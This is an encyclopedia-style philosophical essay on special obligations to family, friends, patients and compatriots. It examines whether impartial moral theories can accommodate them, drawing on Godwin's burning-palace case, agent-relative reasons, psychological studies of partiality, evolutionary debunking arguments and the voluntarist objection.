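# Special obligations to family, patients and citizens, and whether a universal moral theory can account for them

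## What special obligations are, and what it means for a moral theory to be universal

A special obligation is a moral duty that a person owes to particular people, rather than to everyone, because of a relationship, a role or a past act. Parents owe care to their own children, doctors owe attention to their own patients, and many people believe that fellow citizens owe one another help that they do not owe to foreigners. Philosophers contrast these obligations with general duties (also called natural duties), which everyone owes to all other people simply because they are people. General duties include the duty not to kill and the duty to give at least some help to someone in danger.

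Special obligations are difficult to reconcile with a universal moral theory. If everyone matters equally, it is hard to say why a father should feed his own daughter before an equally hungry girl down the road, yet most people would think badly of a father who saw no reason to put his daughter first. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, listed children, parents, friends, benefactors, pupils, patients, clients, colleagues and fellow citizens among the people to whom most of us believe we have special obligations, and thought that common-sense morality consists largely of these obligations.

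### Telling special obligations from general duties

A duty can be owed to only one person and still be general rather than special. In an example from Diane Jeske's *Special Obligations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in a bar knows that somebody has poisoned the drink of the woman beside him. He must warn her, and he owes the warning to her alone because nobody else's drink is poisoned. Jeske counts the duty as general because he owes it to her as a rational or sentient being in danger. His seat and his knowledge merely put him in a position to help, and anyone else with the same seat and knowledge would have to warn her too. Jeske contrasts this with a promise to remind a friend, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent. The duty to remind her is explained by the promise, not by her nature as a rational being. Jeske admits that the distinction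 needs more work, because a defender of special obligations still has to say why having made a promise is the right sort of fact about a person to ground a special obligation and sitting on a particular bar stool is not.

*Families, Nations, and Strangers* (Scheffler, 1995) sorts special obligations into four kinds by their source. Contractual duties arise from promises and agreements. People owe reparative duties to those they have wronged or harmed, and duties of gratitude to their benefactors. Associative duties come from belonging to a relationship or group, such as a family or a nation.

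Role obligations can overlap with these other categories. A role obligation is a requirement attached to a social position, such as doctor or parent, and the purpose of the position determines what is required. A doctor's obligations to a patient may rest on both a role and an agreement, and a mother has both a role and a relationship. But a role does not create moral obligations just because it has tasks attached to it. Jeske points out that the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp also had assigned tasks, and he had no moral duty to carry them out.

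Associative duties cause the most trouble, partly because they are so varied. People have claimed them towards relatives, neighbours, colleagues, co-religionists, fellow union members, and members of the same team or gang. Scheffler could find no obvious feature that all these ties share. Only some involve people who depend on one another, and most compatriots never meet. The ties also differ in whether they are chosen. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, distinguish explicit commitments, such as promises, from tacit commitments to friends and from commitments that nobody acquires voluntarily, such as those to parents. What Scheffler calls the voluntarist objection concerns whether an unchosen tie can bind anyone at all. He explains the variety of associative duties by suggesting that almost any group or relationship that matters to the people in it can come to look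 to them like a source of duties.

That would also explain why people who are certain of their own associative duties are often unmoved by other people's. Someone with no doubts about what she owes her sister may find the idea of special duties to co-nationals faintly sinister. She may well be a cosmopolitan, which in this debate means someone who holds that duties of justice or aid do not fundamentally depend on shared citizenship. She can consistently hold that view and still firmly believe in special duties to family.

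### Reasons that belong to one person

Philosophers usually define special obligations more precisely by asking who shares the reason behind them. An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone in a position to act on it would have. An agent-relative reason, such as "she is my daughter", belongs to one person and not necessarily to others equally able to act. The terms are Parfit's, and he cautions that calling a reason agent-relative means only that other people may lack it. A girl's mother and father can both have the reason "she is my daughter", and it is still agent-relative.

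Thomas Nagel, who had drawn the distinction earlier under other names, looked at the form of the reason instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains his account with a phone call. A woman has reason to ring a friend, because the call will make the friend happy. There are two general principles that might lie behind this:

- For any person p and any act A, if A will make someone happy, then p has reason to do A.
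- For any person p and any act A, if A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to do A.

Under the first principle, the friendship is incidental, and a call that pleased a stranger just as much would do just as well, whereas under the second, the friendship is what provides the reason to call. The second principle is agent-relative because its "if" clause refers back to p, the person who has the reason. But it begins "for any person", as the first does, so an agent-relative reason can fall under a fully general principle. Much of the later discussion depends on this point.

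Jeske tightens Parfit's version into a test. A reason is agent-neutral if and only if, necessarily, anyone would have that same reason if they were in a causal position to act on it. Every other reason is agent-relative. In Jeske's example, Peter could buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. If enjoyment is good in itself, Mary's enjoyment gives Peter a reason to buy the dinner. Paul could buy it too, so he has the same reason, and the reason is agent-neutral. But if Peter is Mary's friend and Paul is not, defenders of special obligations will say that Peter has a further reason, which comes from the friendship. Paul does not have this further reason, and no improvement in his circumstances would give it to him. If he were richer than Peter and could buy a much better dinner, his agent-neutral reason might be stronger than Peter's, but he would still lack the reason that comes from friendship.

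So there can be reasons of both kinds for a single act, and the test applies to each reason separately. The example clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it does not prove that R* exists. Someone who thinks that friendship matters only for the enjoyment it produces will say that Peter has only R.

Physical nearness does not create a special obligation. A person on a riverbank must try to save someone drowning in front of her, but anybody else standing there would have the same duty. So would a person miles away who could press a button to start a machine that pulled the swimmer out. Distance matters here only because it affects what people can do. An argument that people should look after their neighbours because their neighbours are nearby therefore relies on a general duty rather than a special one.

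Agent-relative reasons also extend well beyond special obligations. They include a person's reason to look after his own interests and, on many views, his reason not to coerce people. Parfit contrasts the aim that there be less coercion in the world, which everyone could share, with each person's aim not to coerce anyone himself. McNaughton and Rawling separate such constraints from duties of special relationship because the duty not to coerce is owed to everybody. A philosopher could therefore accept agent-relative reasons and still doubt that special obligations are among them. Nagel came close to this position. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), he accepted other agent-relative reasons but was less confident that an agent-neutral theory could not accommodate obligations to people closely related to us.

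### Requirements, permissions and strength

Favouring one's own people can be required or only permitted. A prerogative permits a person to do less than the impartial best for their own sake or for the sake of their own people. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, gives the example of being permitted to give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger. A person who helps the stranger does nothing wrong if favouring the friend is only a prerogative, but if it is a special obligation, she has failed her friend, who has a complaint against her.

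Lange sets out four possible positions: there are neither prerogatives nor special obligations of this sort, only prerogatives, only obligations, or both. Lange thinks most people hold the last. The distinction between prerogatives and obligations matters because many defences of partiality argue from the burden of having to treat everyone alike, and such arguments most directly support a prerogative. They can show that a mother may save her son before two strangers, but more is needed to show that she would wrong him by not doing so.

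People also commonly believe that special obligations are stronger than general duties, and Scheffler found three different things packed into that belief.

Special obligations can differ from obligations to strangers in three ways. First, a man may have to bear a greater burden to help his brother than to give comparable help to a stranger. Second, if his brother and a stranger need the same help and he can help only one, he may be required to help his brother, even though he would have been required to help the stranger had the stranger been the only one in need. Sometimes he may have to help his brother even when the stranger's need is more urgent. Third, a special obligation may override moral constraints that an obligation to a stranger would not. Some people think a man could be justified in harming somebody, or in violating somebody's property rights, to get his brother a badly needed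 benefit, when it would be wrong to do the same for a stranger.

Scheffler marks this last idea as more controversial, with reason. One can easily believe that a father should spend all his savings on his daughter's treatment before anyone else's, but should not steal to pay for it. Someone who believes both accepts that special obligations have special strength in how much they can require us to sacrifice and in whose needs come first, but not in what they can override.

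Special obligations can strengthen the duty not to harm as well as the duty to help. Scheffler imagines the driver of a runaway trolley that is approaching a fork, with the driver's brother trapped on one branch and a stranger on the other. On the view he describes, the driver ought to steer towards the stranger, because the duty not to harm a brother is stronger than the duty not to harm a stranger.

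On most accounts, even strong special obligations are pro tanto, which means that they have weight but other considerations can outweigh them. Parfit, for example, held that he ought not to save his child from a cut or bruise rather than save a stranger's life, but that he ought to save his child from some harm rather than save a stranger from a somewhat greater one. He did not say how much greater the stranger's harm must be to outweigh his obligation to his child.

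### Three things "universal" can mean

Whether a universal moral theory has room for any of this depends on what "universal" means, and the word covers at least three ideas.

Universalizability requires a moral principle to apply in the same way to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. It stops people from making exceptions of themselves. A man who thinks others should repay their debts must think he should repay his. By itself the requirement is weak. Troy Jollimore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), describes a racist who holds that members of one race matter more than everyone else and sincerely believes that everyone, including those he ranks lower, ought to agree. His view satisfies universalizability on a minimal reading. A stricter test is whether he would still endorse the view from the position of the people it disfavours. He almost certainly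 would not, but Jollimore notes that few moral principles of any kind would win endorsement from every position.

First-order impartiality, which means giving everyone's interests equal weight in each choice, is far more demanding. The main theory that includes it is act consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone equally. On this theory, a parent acts wrongly if she feeds her own children when she could do more good by giving the same food to hungrier strangers.

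Second-order impartiality means choosing rules or principles that are justified to everyone equally, even if they let people favour their own. Rule consequentialism and contractualism both work this way. Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles that no one could reasonably reject.

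In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker similarly distinguishes between applying rules impartially, using impartial benevolence to guide action directly, and assessing the rules themselves impartially. A single case can call for one kind of impartiality and not another. For example, a judge who enforces a child-support law against strangers but lets a golfing partner off is applying the law partially, even though the law requires parents to provide for their own children in particular.

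Now take the principle that everyone should care for their own children. It is universalizable. It holds for every parent, and a father who accepts it must accept that the woman next door should put her children ahead of his. It breaches first-order impartiality just as plainly, since it has him put his daughter's interests ahead of another child's when the two children's needs are the same. Whether it satisfies second-order impartiality depends on the argument for it, and on what the full set of rules does for children who have no parents to care for them. (Scheffler's distributive objection, that special obligations heap benefits on people who already have the good fortune to be in families and friendships, presses on the same spot.)

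Some quick arguments on both sides therefore fail. A universal principle can refer to "my" child, so special obligations do not conflict with universal morality merely because they contain that reference. The fact that everyone has such obligations also does not reconcile them with equal concern for all, because a principle can be universalizable without requiring equal concern.

The dispute is over whether special obligations are basic or derivative. An obligation is derivative if all its force comes from a more general duty. Reductionism is the view that all special obligations are derivative, and non-reductionism is the view that some are basic. Both sides can agree that a father should feed his daughter first but disagree about why. The reductionist might say that children do best when particular adults are responsible for them, and the non-reductionist might say that the reason is simply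 that she is his daughter. They may also disagree about what he should do if circumstances change, because a derivative obligation lapses when the more general duty no longer supports it.

### Self-referential altruism

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad named the everyday view "self-referential altruism". It is altruistic because it often requires people to sacrifice their own happiness, and occasionally their lives, for others. It is self-referential because those others stand in certain relations to the agent. Broad pictured each person at the centre of a set of concentric circles, with parents, children and benefactors near the middle. The outermost ring contains the people and animals to whom the agent owes only what Broad called "common humanity".

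Broad also defined what it means for one obligation to be more urgent than another. A person's obligation to A is more urgent than his obligation to B if it would be right to secure a certain minimum for A before considering B at all. The higher the minimum, the greater the difference in urgency. On this account, a mother puts her son first up to a point, after which she also considers other people's claims. If she instead gave her son's interests a fixed weight, such as double, there would be no such point.

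The view is philosophically contentious because of its claim about what grounds special obligations. According to Broad, common sense takes the special relations themselves to be the "ultimate and sufficient ground" of these obligations, which makes it a non-reductionist view. Broad also noticed that people apply the view to their opponents. An Englishman grants that a German ought to make sacrifices for Germany, even if this harms England, and a German grants the same about an Englishman. Broad thought this suggested a genuine though limited obligation rather than a mere prejudice in favour of one's own nation. It is decent evidence that people hold the belief in universalizable form, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, since supporters of rival football clubs often grant each other's loyalties in a similar way.

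Broad called the opposing view neutralism. It holds that each person's fundamental duty is to maximise the balance of good over bad experiences among all conscious beings, with no special duty to oneself or to anyone else as such. To defend this view, Broad argued, a neutralist must first hold that common sense is wrong about where special obligations get their force. She must then derive whichever of them are valid from the one fundamental duty, presumably by pointing out that people have limited power, sympathies and knowledge of what others need, so more good comes about if each person looks mainly after a few. Finally, she must explain how nearly everyone came to make the mistake. Broad suggested that societies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, and only for the group, would tend to outlast both societies of egoists and societies of people equally devoted to everyone,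 and that their moral beliefs would spread with them.

Broad concluded that the popularity of self-referential altruism is not a conclusive objection to neutralism. Explaining why the view is popular does not refute it either. Jeske says of similar evolutionary explanations that showing where a belief came from does not show that it is false, and that natural selection may also have shaped people's trust in elementary logic.

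## The argument that special obligations are exceptions to impartial morality

### Godwin's fire

Philosophers usually start from a case in William Godwin's *Political Justice* (1793). A palace is on fire, and a rescuer has time to save either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, or a servant. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a thinly disguised attack on the French monarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), the servant in the first edition is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother. Godwin later changed her to a valet, who might be the rescuer's father.

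Godwin answered that the rescuer should save Fénelon. He thought Fénelon capable of a more refined happiness than a servant, and he expected *Telemachus* to rid thousands of readers of some vice or error, after which they would improve the lives of people around them. He held that the servant, too, ought to choose to die in Fénelon's place, and that a family tie between servant and rescuer would not change the answer. He asked what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could justify overturning an impartial verdict.

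Godwin foresaw the reply that a son owes his father something for bringing him up. He answered that a benefactor deserves esteem for his benevolence, which has the same merit whoever receives it. Two people cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, he argued, because one benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the other. Here Godwin assumes what he needed to prove, since the argument works only if preferring someone means ranking him higher. A woman who saves her father rather than Fénelon need not think him the better man. Her reason may be only that he is her father, and another woman can have the same reason to save her own father without contradicting her. Such reasons are agent-relative, and Godwin's argument excludes them from the start.

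Godwin later softened his position, but only about motives. In 1800 a clergyman, Samuel Parr, preached a sermon against Godwin's doctrine of universal benevolence. Godwin's reply the next year, *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, separated the motive of a virtuous act from the criterion that makes it virtuous. Godwin had always accepted that people should ordinarily provide for their families before strangers, but he now thought he had been wrong to slight the ordinary affections as motives for doing so. Parents should look after their children out of love, he argued, but their care is virtuous only so far as it serves the general good. A father should attend to his child because the child is one member of the human family, and the one he is best placed to help.

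Godwin now said that few people would severely blame a man for saving his father from the fire, since the feeling behind the act would lead him to do a great deal of good elsewhere. He also allowed that saving Fénelon might do more harm than it seemed to, because the rescuer would have to act against a habit of affection that does good every day, and so might damage it. But he denied that a rescuer who chooses Fénelon must be cold, and said that anyone who did so without an ardent love of Fénelon's excellence, and of the millions he might help, would be a monster.

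In *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, the clergyman Sydney Smith welcomed Godwin's recantation of the idea that general utility should be the immediate motive of action. But Godwin had recanted only about motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never abandoned the case, and he regretted not using the more persuasive example of Brutus, who put his sons to death to save the Roman republic.

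Godwin started from a principle and derived a verdict about the mother. Most readers reason in the opposite direction. They are surer that a daughter should save her mother than of any principle that forbids it, so they reject the principle. The principle and the ordinary verdict cannot both be right, but logic alone does not settle which one to reject.

Godwin's fire case is a poor test in one respect, because it sets one life against the moral improvement of thousands. Someone who thinks that special obligations are strong but pro tanto could agree that the rescuer should save Fénelon, if his book would do that much good, and still hold that "she is my mother" is a weighty reason to save her instead. Many readers also recoil from Godwin's ranking of people by their worth, and someone who believes in equal concern for everyone might well do so too.

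Jeske, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines someone who can give either x units of good to a friend or x + 1 units to a stranger. Act consequentialism requires her to help the stranger, unless doing so has other bad effects, such as damaging her character or the friendship. Most people would help the friend. They also think it is wrong to break a promise merely because breaking it would do slightly more good.

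### The argument step by step

These reactions can be turned into an argument against impartial theories:

1. People judge that a relationship can create a moral obligation by itself, apart from any good that comes of honouring it.
2. Considered moral judgements of this kind are evidence about what morality requires.
3. Impartial moral theories imply that no relationship creates an obligation by itself.
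4. So there is evidence that impartial moral theories are false or incomplete.

An act consequentialist can agree that parents should usually feed their own children first, because doing so produces more good. But she denies that the relationship by itself gives them any reason beyond that good. A judgement therefore supports the argument only if people would still make it without those benefits, which is why Jeske's example rules out further effects.

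Premise 3 is plainly true of act consequentialism. Rule consequentialists and contractualists can at least endorse rules that mention "my child", but whether this is enough depends on how they justify those rules. Kantian theories can face the same complaint because, as Lange notes, they may seem to set aside who particular people are and what they are committed to.

The conclusion is also a bigger problem for some theories than for others. A theory of what people owe to everyone could be incomplete without being false, and its defenders could add special obligations alongside it. But act consequentialists claim that their theory is a complete account of right action, so any omission would make it false.

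### One thought too many

Two cases from 1976 often appear beside Godwin's, and his distinction between motive and criterion helps in reading them.

In *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would have the man reason that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replied that the second thought is "one thought too many". The man's wife might reasonably hope that his motivating thought, fully spelled out, was simply that she was his wife.

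In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories*, Michael Stocker imagines a patient who is bored and restless after a long illness. A friend visits, and the patient thanks him warmly. The friend protests that he is only doing his duty, or whatever will do the most good. The patient takes this for modesty until he realizes that the friend means it literally and came because he could think of nobody who needed cheering up more.

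In Stocker's story, the visitor was right to come, and the problem is his motive. Acting from a special obligation would hardly help, since a friend who says he came because friends have a duty to visit is nearly as disappointing. Similarly, Williams and his opponents agree that the husband may save his wife. Williams objects to his consulting a rule about it, and a rule about special obligations to wives would be as much of an extra thought as a rule about the general good.

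Both cases support the claim that in a good friendship or marriage people act for each other's sake without first checking a principle. This is a claim about motives, so it doesn't directly support premise 1. A conclusion about rightness needs a further assumption, such as that whatever moves a good friend also makes the act right. Godwin rejected that assumption in 1801. He would have wanted the visitor to come out of affection, and would have judged the visit by its effects. Stocker thought that living this way splits people, because what moves them is no longer what they believe justifies their actions. This split is the "schizophrenia" of his title. It is a real drawback, but a theory that has it could still be correct about which acts are right.

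We can change Stocker's hospital case to test whether the visitor acts rightly. Suppose that on his way in he learns that a stranger on another ward is slightly lonelier than his friend, and he visits the stranger instead. He may do so with real warmth, so his motive need not be at fault. If his friend still has a complaint, it is about what he did. This version has the same structure as Jeske's choice between x and x + 1, and it is a better example for critics of impartial morality than Stocker's original.

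### What people judge

Premise 1 is partly a claim about what people think, so psychologists can test it. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) reports five preregistered studies with paid online participants in the United States, who read short stories about someone who helped, or failed to help, a stranger or a relative. In one story, John notices someone moving into a flat down the hall and helps carry the furniture. Depending on the version, the newcomer is a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In other versions, both are moving in and he helps only one. From the third study on, there were also versions in which he stays in and plays video games instead of helping.

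The table gives average ratings of how morally good the person in the story was. In each pair, the first figure is for helping (or ignoring) a stranger and the second for helping (or ignoring) a relative.

| Study | Participants | Scale | Helped the only person in need | Helped one of two | Helped nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 1–7 | 6.27 / 6.07 | 4.91 / 5.35 | – |
| 2 | 193 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.02 | 3.07 / 3.38 | – |
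| 3 | 304 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.14 | 3.02 / 3.45 | 2.21 / 2.06 |
| 4 | 305 | 1–9 | 7.73 / 7.63 | 5.80 / 6.35 | 4.80 / 4.28 |

When only one person needed help, people got slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative. The difference was not significant in the third and fourth studies, but McManus and colleagues found it again when they pooled their results. This difference makes sense if people think they owe help to relatives, because doing what one owes earns less praise than doing more. When a stranger and a relative both needed help, participants thought better of the person who chose the relative. They also thought worse of someone who ignored a relative than of someone who ignored a stranger.

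In the fourth study, participants also rated whether the person had violated or fulfilled an obligation, on a scale from 1 to 9 with 5 as the midpoint. They gave an average rating of 6.27 for choosing the relative over the stranger and 5.20 for choosing the stranger. Believers in special obligations would expect a gap in this direction, but 5.20 is still slightly above the midpoint. On average, participants did not think that John had violated an obligation by helping the stranger first, though they thought he had done less well than he might have. Average ratings fell below the midpoint only when the person helped nobody, to 4.88 for ignoring a stranger and 4.30 for ignoring a relative. This looks more like a belief in a modest duty to help one's cousin than a belief that passing her over for a stranger is wrong. However, moving furniture is a small matter, and the ratings might have been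 further apart if the cousin had needed something more important.

The fifth study, with 388 participants, added jobs that call for impartiality. Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students who want to meet on their only day off, and one of them is her cousin's daughter. Here participants thought better of Debbie if she met the student she did not know, which suggests people do not think relatives should always come first. When only one student wrote and Debbie turned her down, participants judged Debbie no more harshly if the student was her relative. If kinship carried a fixed weight that the professor's role outweighed, refusing a relative should have looked worse than refusing a stranger when no other student had asked to meet. The role seems instead to have cancelled the family obligation. This reading is tentative because it rests on finding no difference, and a cousin's daughter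 is a fairly distant relative.

These results partly support the words "by itself". John has not spoken to his cousin in years, so friendship does not explain the judgement. But participants may have assumed that the cousin would expect help and would feel hurt to see John carrying someone else's sofa, and an act consequentialist counts hurt feelings too. To rule out this explanation, an experiment would have to tell participants that the cousin would never find out or would not mind, and then see whether the difference remained.

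Most of the ratings also concern the person rather than the act. McManus and colleagues asked how good and how trustworthy the person was. In the fourth study, someone who chose the relative was rated more trustworthy than someone who chose the stranger (6.28 versus 5.38), and this gap was larger than the gap in goodness. Godwin predicted something like this when he said that few would severely blame a man for saving his father. People reasonably want friends and relatives who will put them first, and can think less of someone who would not, whatever they believe about the act.

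Other studies have found similar results. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 2,086 participants, on whom people prefer as social partners. People had a robust preference for partners who rejected one part of consequentialism, harming one person to save many, and a weaker preference for partners who rejected another part, treating everyone's well-being as equally important.

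Evidence also suggests that some of the disapproval rests on a mistake. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a paper on the psychology of utilitarian thinking, describes earlier experiments in which people judged impartial acts less moral than partial ones because they inferred that the impartial person lacked empathy and compassion. The paper itself found that people who endorse impartial helping tend to show more empathic concern. It mentions Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who is absorbed in a distant African tribe and barely notices her own family. Readers who picture every impartial helper as Mrs Jellyby are condemning neglect and disorder as well as impartiality.

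Intuitions about who must help whom seem to vary with age and culture. *Does Distance Matter*, a pair of studies of adults and of children aged five to nine in the United States, found that younger children were far more likely than older children and adults to think people had to help others. Older children and adults tended to think that bystanders had no such obligation, and they paid more attention to physical distance. In *How Development and Culture Shape Intuitions About Prosocial Obligations*, Julia Marshall and colleagues (2022) compared children and adults in five societies. The younger children generally thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help someone in need. Older children and adults thought parents were more obligated than friends, and friends more than strangers, but the size of the difference varied between societies.

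In *Universalism*, Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden (2025) extended the comparison to 60 countries by asking people to divide hypothetical money between strangers and members of their own groups. They found large differences between and within countries. How people divide money shows how much they favour their own groups, which is not quite the same as what they think they owe them, so the survey is only indirect evidence about premise 1. Together, the studies make it likely that most adults in the places studied believe in special obligations to family, though how firmly they believe in them varies. It is much less certain that people think these obligations would still hold if nobody benefited from them.

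### Would evolution have given people these beliefs anyway?

Premise 2 could fail even if nearly everyone believed in special obligations. Beliefs are evidence only if holding them is somehow connected to their being true, and evolutionary theory offers an explanation of partiality to kin that does not depend on whether we have special obligations to them.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 how natural selection can favour helping relatives at a cost to oneself. Roughly, a gene that disposes its bearer to help will spread when

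*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses in expected offspring, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* measures how likely the two are to share the gene through common descent. For a child or full sibling *r* is 1/2, and for a first cousin it is 1/8. Helping a sister therefore pays, in this sense, when she gains more than twice what the helper loses, and helping a cousin pays when she gains more than eight times as much. Behaviour fits the theory at least loosely. McManus and colleagues cite experiments in which people were readier to help those to whom they were more closely related, and kept up uncomfortable exercise for longer when the reward went to a close relative than when it went to a distant one.

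According to the debunking argument, natural selection favoured people who cared most about their kin, and a belief that one must look after one's kin would have strengthened that care. Selection would have favoured the belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that people hold it, however firmly, is no reason to think it true.

Jeske is right that a belief's origin does not show it to be false, but the debunker does not need to show that it is. Someone who learns that his watch stopped at noon yesterday can no longer use it to tell the time, even though it may be noon now. Jeske's comparison with elementary logic helps more. People who reasoned badly about where predators were would have left fewer descendants, so selection favored true beliefs. It is harder to see how the truth of "I owe more to my sister", rather than just the belief, could have helped anyone survive.

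A more serious difficulty is that the argument also threatens impartial theories. Creatures that did not mind pain would have died out, so evolution also explains why people think suffering is bad, and impartial theories depend on that belief. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) applies this reasoning to all evaluative beliefs to argue against the view that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. An impartialist who wants to debunk only partiality has to explain why the argument does not also undermine her own starting points.

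Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argued in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* that equal concern for strangers has no obvious evolutionary benefit, so the belief that everyone's good matters equally is more likely to come from reason. That gives impartiality some advantage. But the belief combines two ideas, that people's good matters and that it matters equally, and only the second looks surprising from an evolutionary point of view. Someone could also reach the second idea by taking a concern that evolved for a small group and extending it by analogy. In that case, its lack of an obvious evolutionary benefit would not show that reason had discovered it.

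The evolutionary explanation also fits some special obligations better than others. It fits John's obligation to the long-lost cousin in his hallway very well, because little connects them except descent. It is less convincing for adopted children, because parents believe they owe them everything they would owe children they had conceived. Friends can return favours, so selection could explain loyalty to them in another way. Doctors are far too recent for natural selection to have produced a specific belief about their duties to patients, although such beliefs may draw on older attitudes to trust and dependence.

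Marshall found that younger children assigned duties to nearly everyone, whereas one might expect the youngest children to hold partial beliefs most strongly if those beliefs were an inborn default. Beliefs that develop late could still have an evolved cause, as puberty does, but late development leaves more room for upbringing and experience, and some of what people learn as they grow up may be moral knowledge. The debunking argument therefore weakens the evidence from intuitions about blood relatives more than the evidence from intuitions about special obligations in general.

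### Accepting the unwelcome conclusion

Some philosophers have followed Godwin and kept the principle. Lange regards Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) as the most forceful defence of the view that nothing justifies partiality. Kagan criticises the moderate morality that most people accept, which sometimes permits them to do less than the impartial best and sometimes forbids them to bring the best about. Moderates agree that there is always some reason to promote the good, since they think it would be fine, and often admirable, to do so. Kagan asks them to explain why people are so often not obliged to act on this reason. Moderates cannot answer by pointing out that hardly anyone believes in such a demanding duty, because Kagan is disputing that common opinion.

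The usual explanation is that always doing what is best would demand too much of people. One of Kagan's replies is that people imagine their own losses more vividly than those of strangers. If they grasped a stranger's suffering as fully as their own, they would be much more willing to make sacrifices to relieve it, so their reluctance partly reflects a failure of imagination. Godwin gave a similar explanation for why readers resisted his verdict on the fire. They can easily picture a father in a burning building, but the benefit of a book, he wrote, is too remote to fill the imagination.

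Kagan's argument bears most directly on permissions. Lange points out that rejecting special obligations would make people freer in one respect, because they would no longer have stricter duties to their families. But Kagan's challenge is at least as hard for someone who believes in special obligations. An appeal to burdens supports only a prerogative, so it cannot explain why a father who is willing to give his daughter's dinner to a hungrier child must not do so. The explanation has to come from what he owes his daughter, and Kagan would ask why that obligation should stop him from doing more good.

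Roger Crisp rejected partiality in his 2018 lecture *Against Partiality*. His seminar paper *Parfit on Love and Partiality* (2018) raised problems for Parfit's arguments that people have reasons to give priority to those they love. Part of the discussion concerned Parfit's account of personal identity, on which a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections and involves no deeper fact. This account might matter because people often defend special concern for a wife or child by comparing it with their special concern for themselves. If there is less to being the same person over time than most people assume, special concern for oneself needs defending too, and the comparison offers weaker support.

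The impartialist can add that the reason "because they are mine" has often led people to act badly. Godwin described parents so besotted that they would let millions perish rather than displease a child, and patriots who celebrated while the bodies of foreigners lay on the battlefield. They were as sure of themselves as any reader is about the burning palace. An impartialist can also explain why ordinary convictions feel as they do. Family affection usually does good, so it makes sense to encourage it and to be wary of people who lack it. People trained in this way will find it horrible to leave a mother in a fire, even on the rare occasion when they should. On this view, someone who saves his mother on such an occasion acts wrongly but deserves little or no blame.

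McManus and colleagues recount that Peter Singer, who argues that we should value strangers and those close to us much more equally, gives 40 per cent of his income to strangers through effective charities. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and remarked that "it is different when it's your mother". People often fail to live up to true principles, so his spending doesn't refute his view, though critics sometimes say it does. But his remark is interesting as testimony, because he had thought about the question for decades and had a strong motive to find no difference. The same dispute arises over whether he had noticed a reason that his theory left out or only felt an affection that it could explain.

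Impartialists rely on intuition too, since nobody has proved that everyone's interests deserve equal weight in every choice, so their position is weaker if they present it as what remains when intuition is set aside. John Cottingham's *The ethical credentials of partiality* argues that an impartial standpoint does not even guarantee respect for all human beings. A spectator who wanted only to maximise human welfare might enslave or eliminate people he considered "low grade". Godwin's comparison of archbishops and valets is an uncomfortable step in that direction. Cottingham also thinks impartiality is unnecessary for such respect, because someone whose ethics begins from partial concern can still have good reasons to develop habits of respect for everyone.

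Most impartialists would reject the spectator's decision, many because it strikes them as monstrous. If they count that reaction as evidence, they need a reason not to count the reaction to leaving one's mother in the fire. The evolutionary argument provides part of that reason, at least for blood relatives, but it does little to discredit the belief that a promise binds even when breaking it would do slightly more good, or that a doctor may not leave her patient for a stranger who would benefit a little more.

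## Two objections: unchosen burdens and unfair advantages

People can distrust special obligations without sharing Godwin's view that everyone's interests count equally in every choice. Scheffler described two objections based on values most people already hold. The voluntarist objection, based on freedom, is that nobody should have to bear extra duties they did nothing to acquire. The distributive objection, based on equality, is that outsiders should not lose out because other people have formed a group.

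### The person who never agreed

Someone who raises the voluntarist objection is speaking up for the person who has the obligation. The argument runs as follows:

1. A special obligation requires a person to do more for some people than he must do for everyone.
2. Nobody can have this extra burden unless he has voluntarily done something to acquire it.
3. People do not choose their parents, their siblings or the country of their birth.
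4. So being born into a family or a country does not by itself add to what a person owes.

The argument depends on premise 2. Scheffler lists several voluntary acts that might satisfy it, including accepting the obligation outright, joining the group, and accepting the benefits of membership. The premise applies only to special obligations. A voluntarist accepts that people must not kill strangers, even though they never agreed not to, and Jeske observes that virtually nobody is a voluntarist about all duties.

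But if unchosen general duties can bind people, being unchosen is not enough to discredit a duty. The voluntarist has to explain why special obligations are different. His best answer is that a stranger's capacity to suffer explains why everyone must avoid hurting her. A man's sister can suffer too, but this explains only what anybody owes her. The voluntarist thinks only the man's own choices could explain why he owes her more. This is a fair challenge to people who believe in unchosen obligations, though it does not prove that they cannot meet it.

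The strictest voluntarists accept only explicit promises and contracts as sources of special obligations. Jeske points out that she never promised her best friend to love and care for her, and that children do not contract with their parents to look after them in old age in return for being brought up. On the strict view, a woman who abandons a friend of thirty years during the friend's chemotherapy has broken no special obligation if she never promised to support her.

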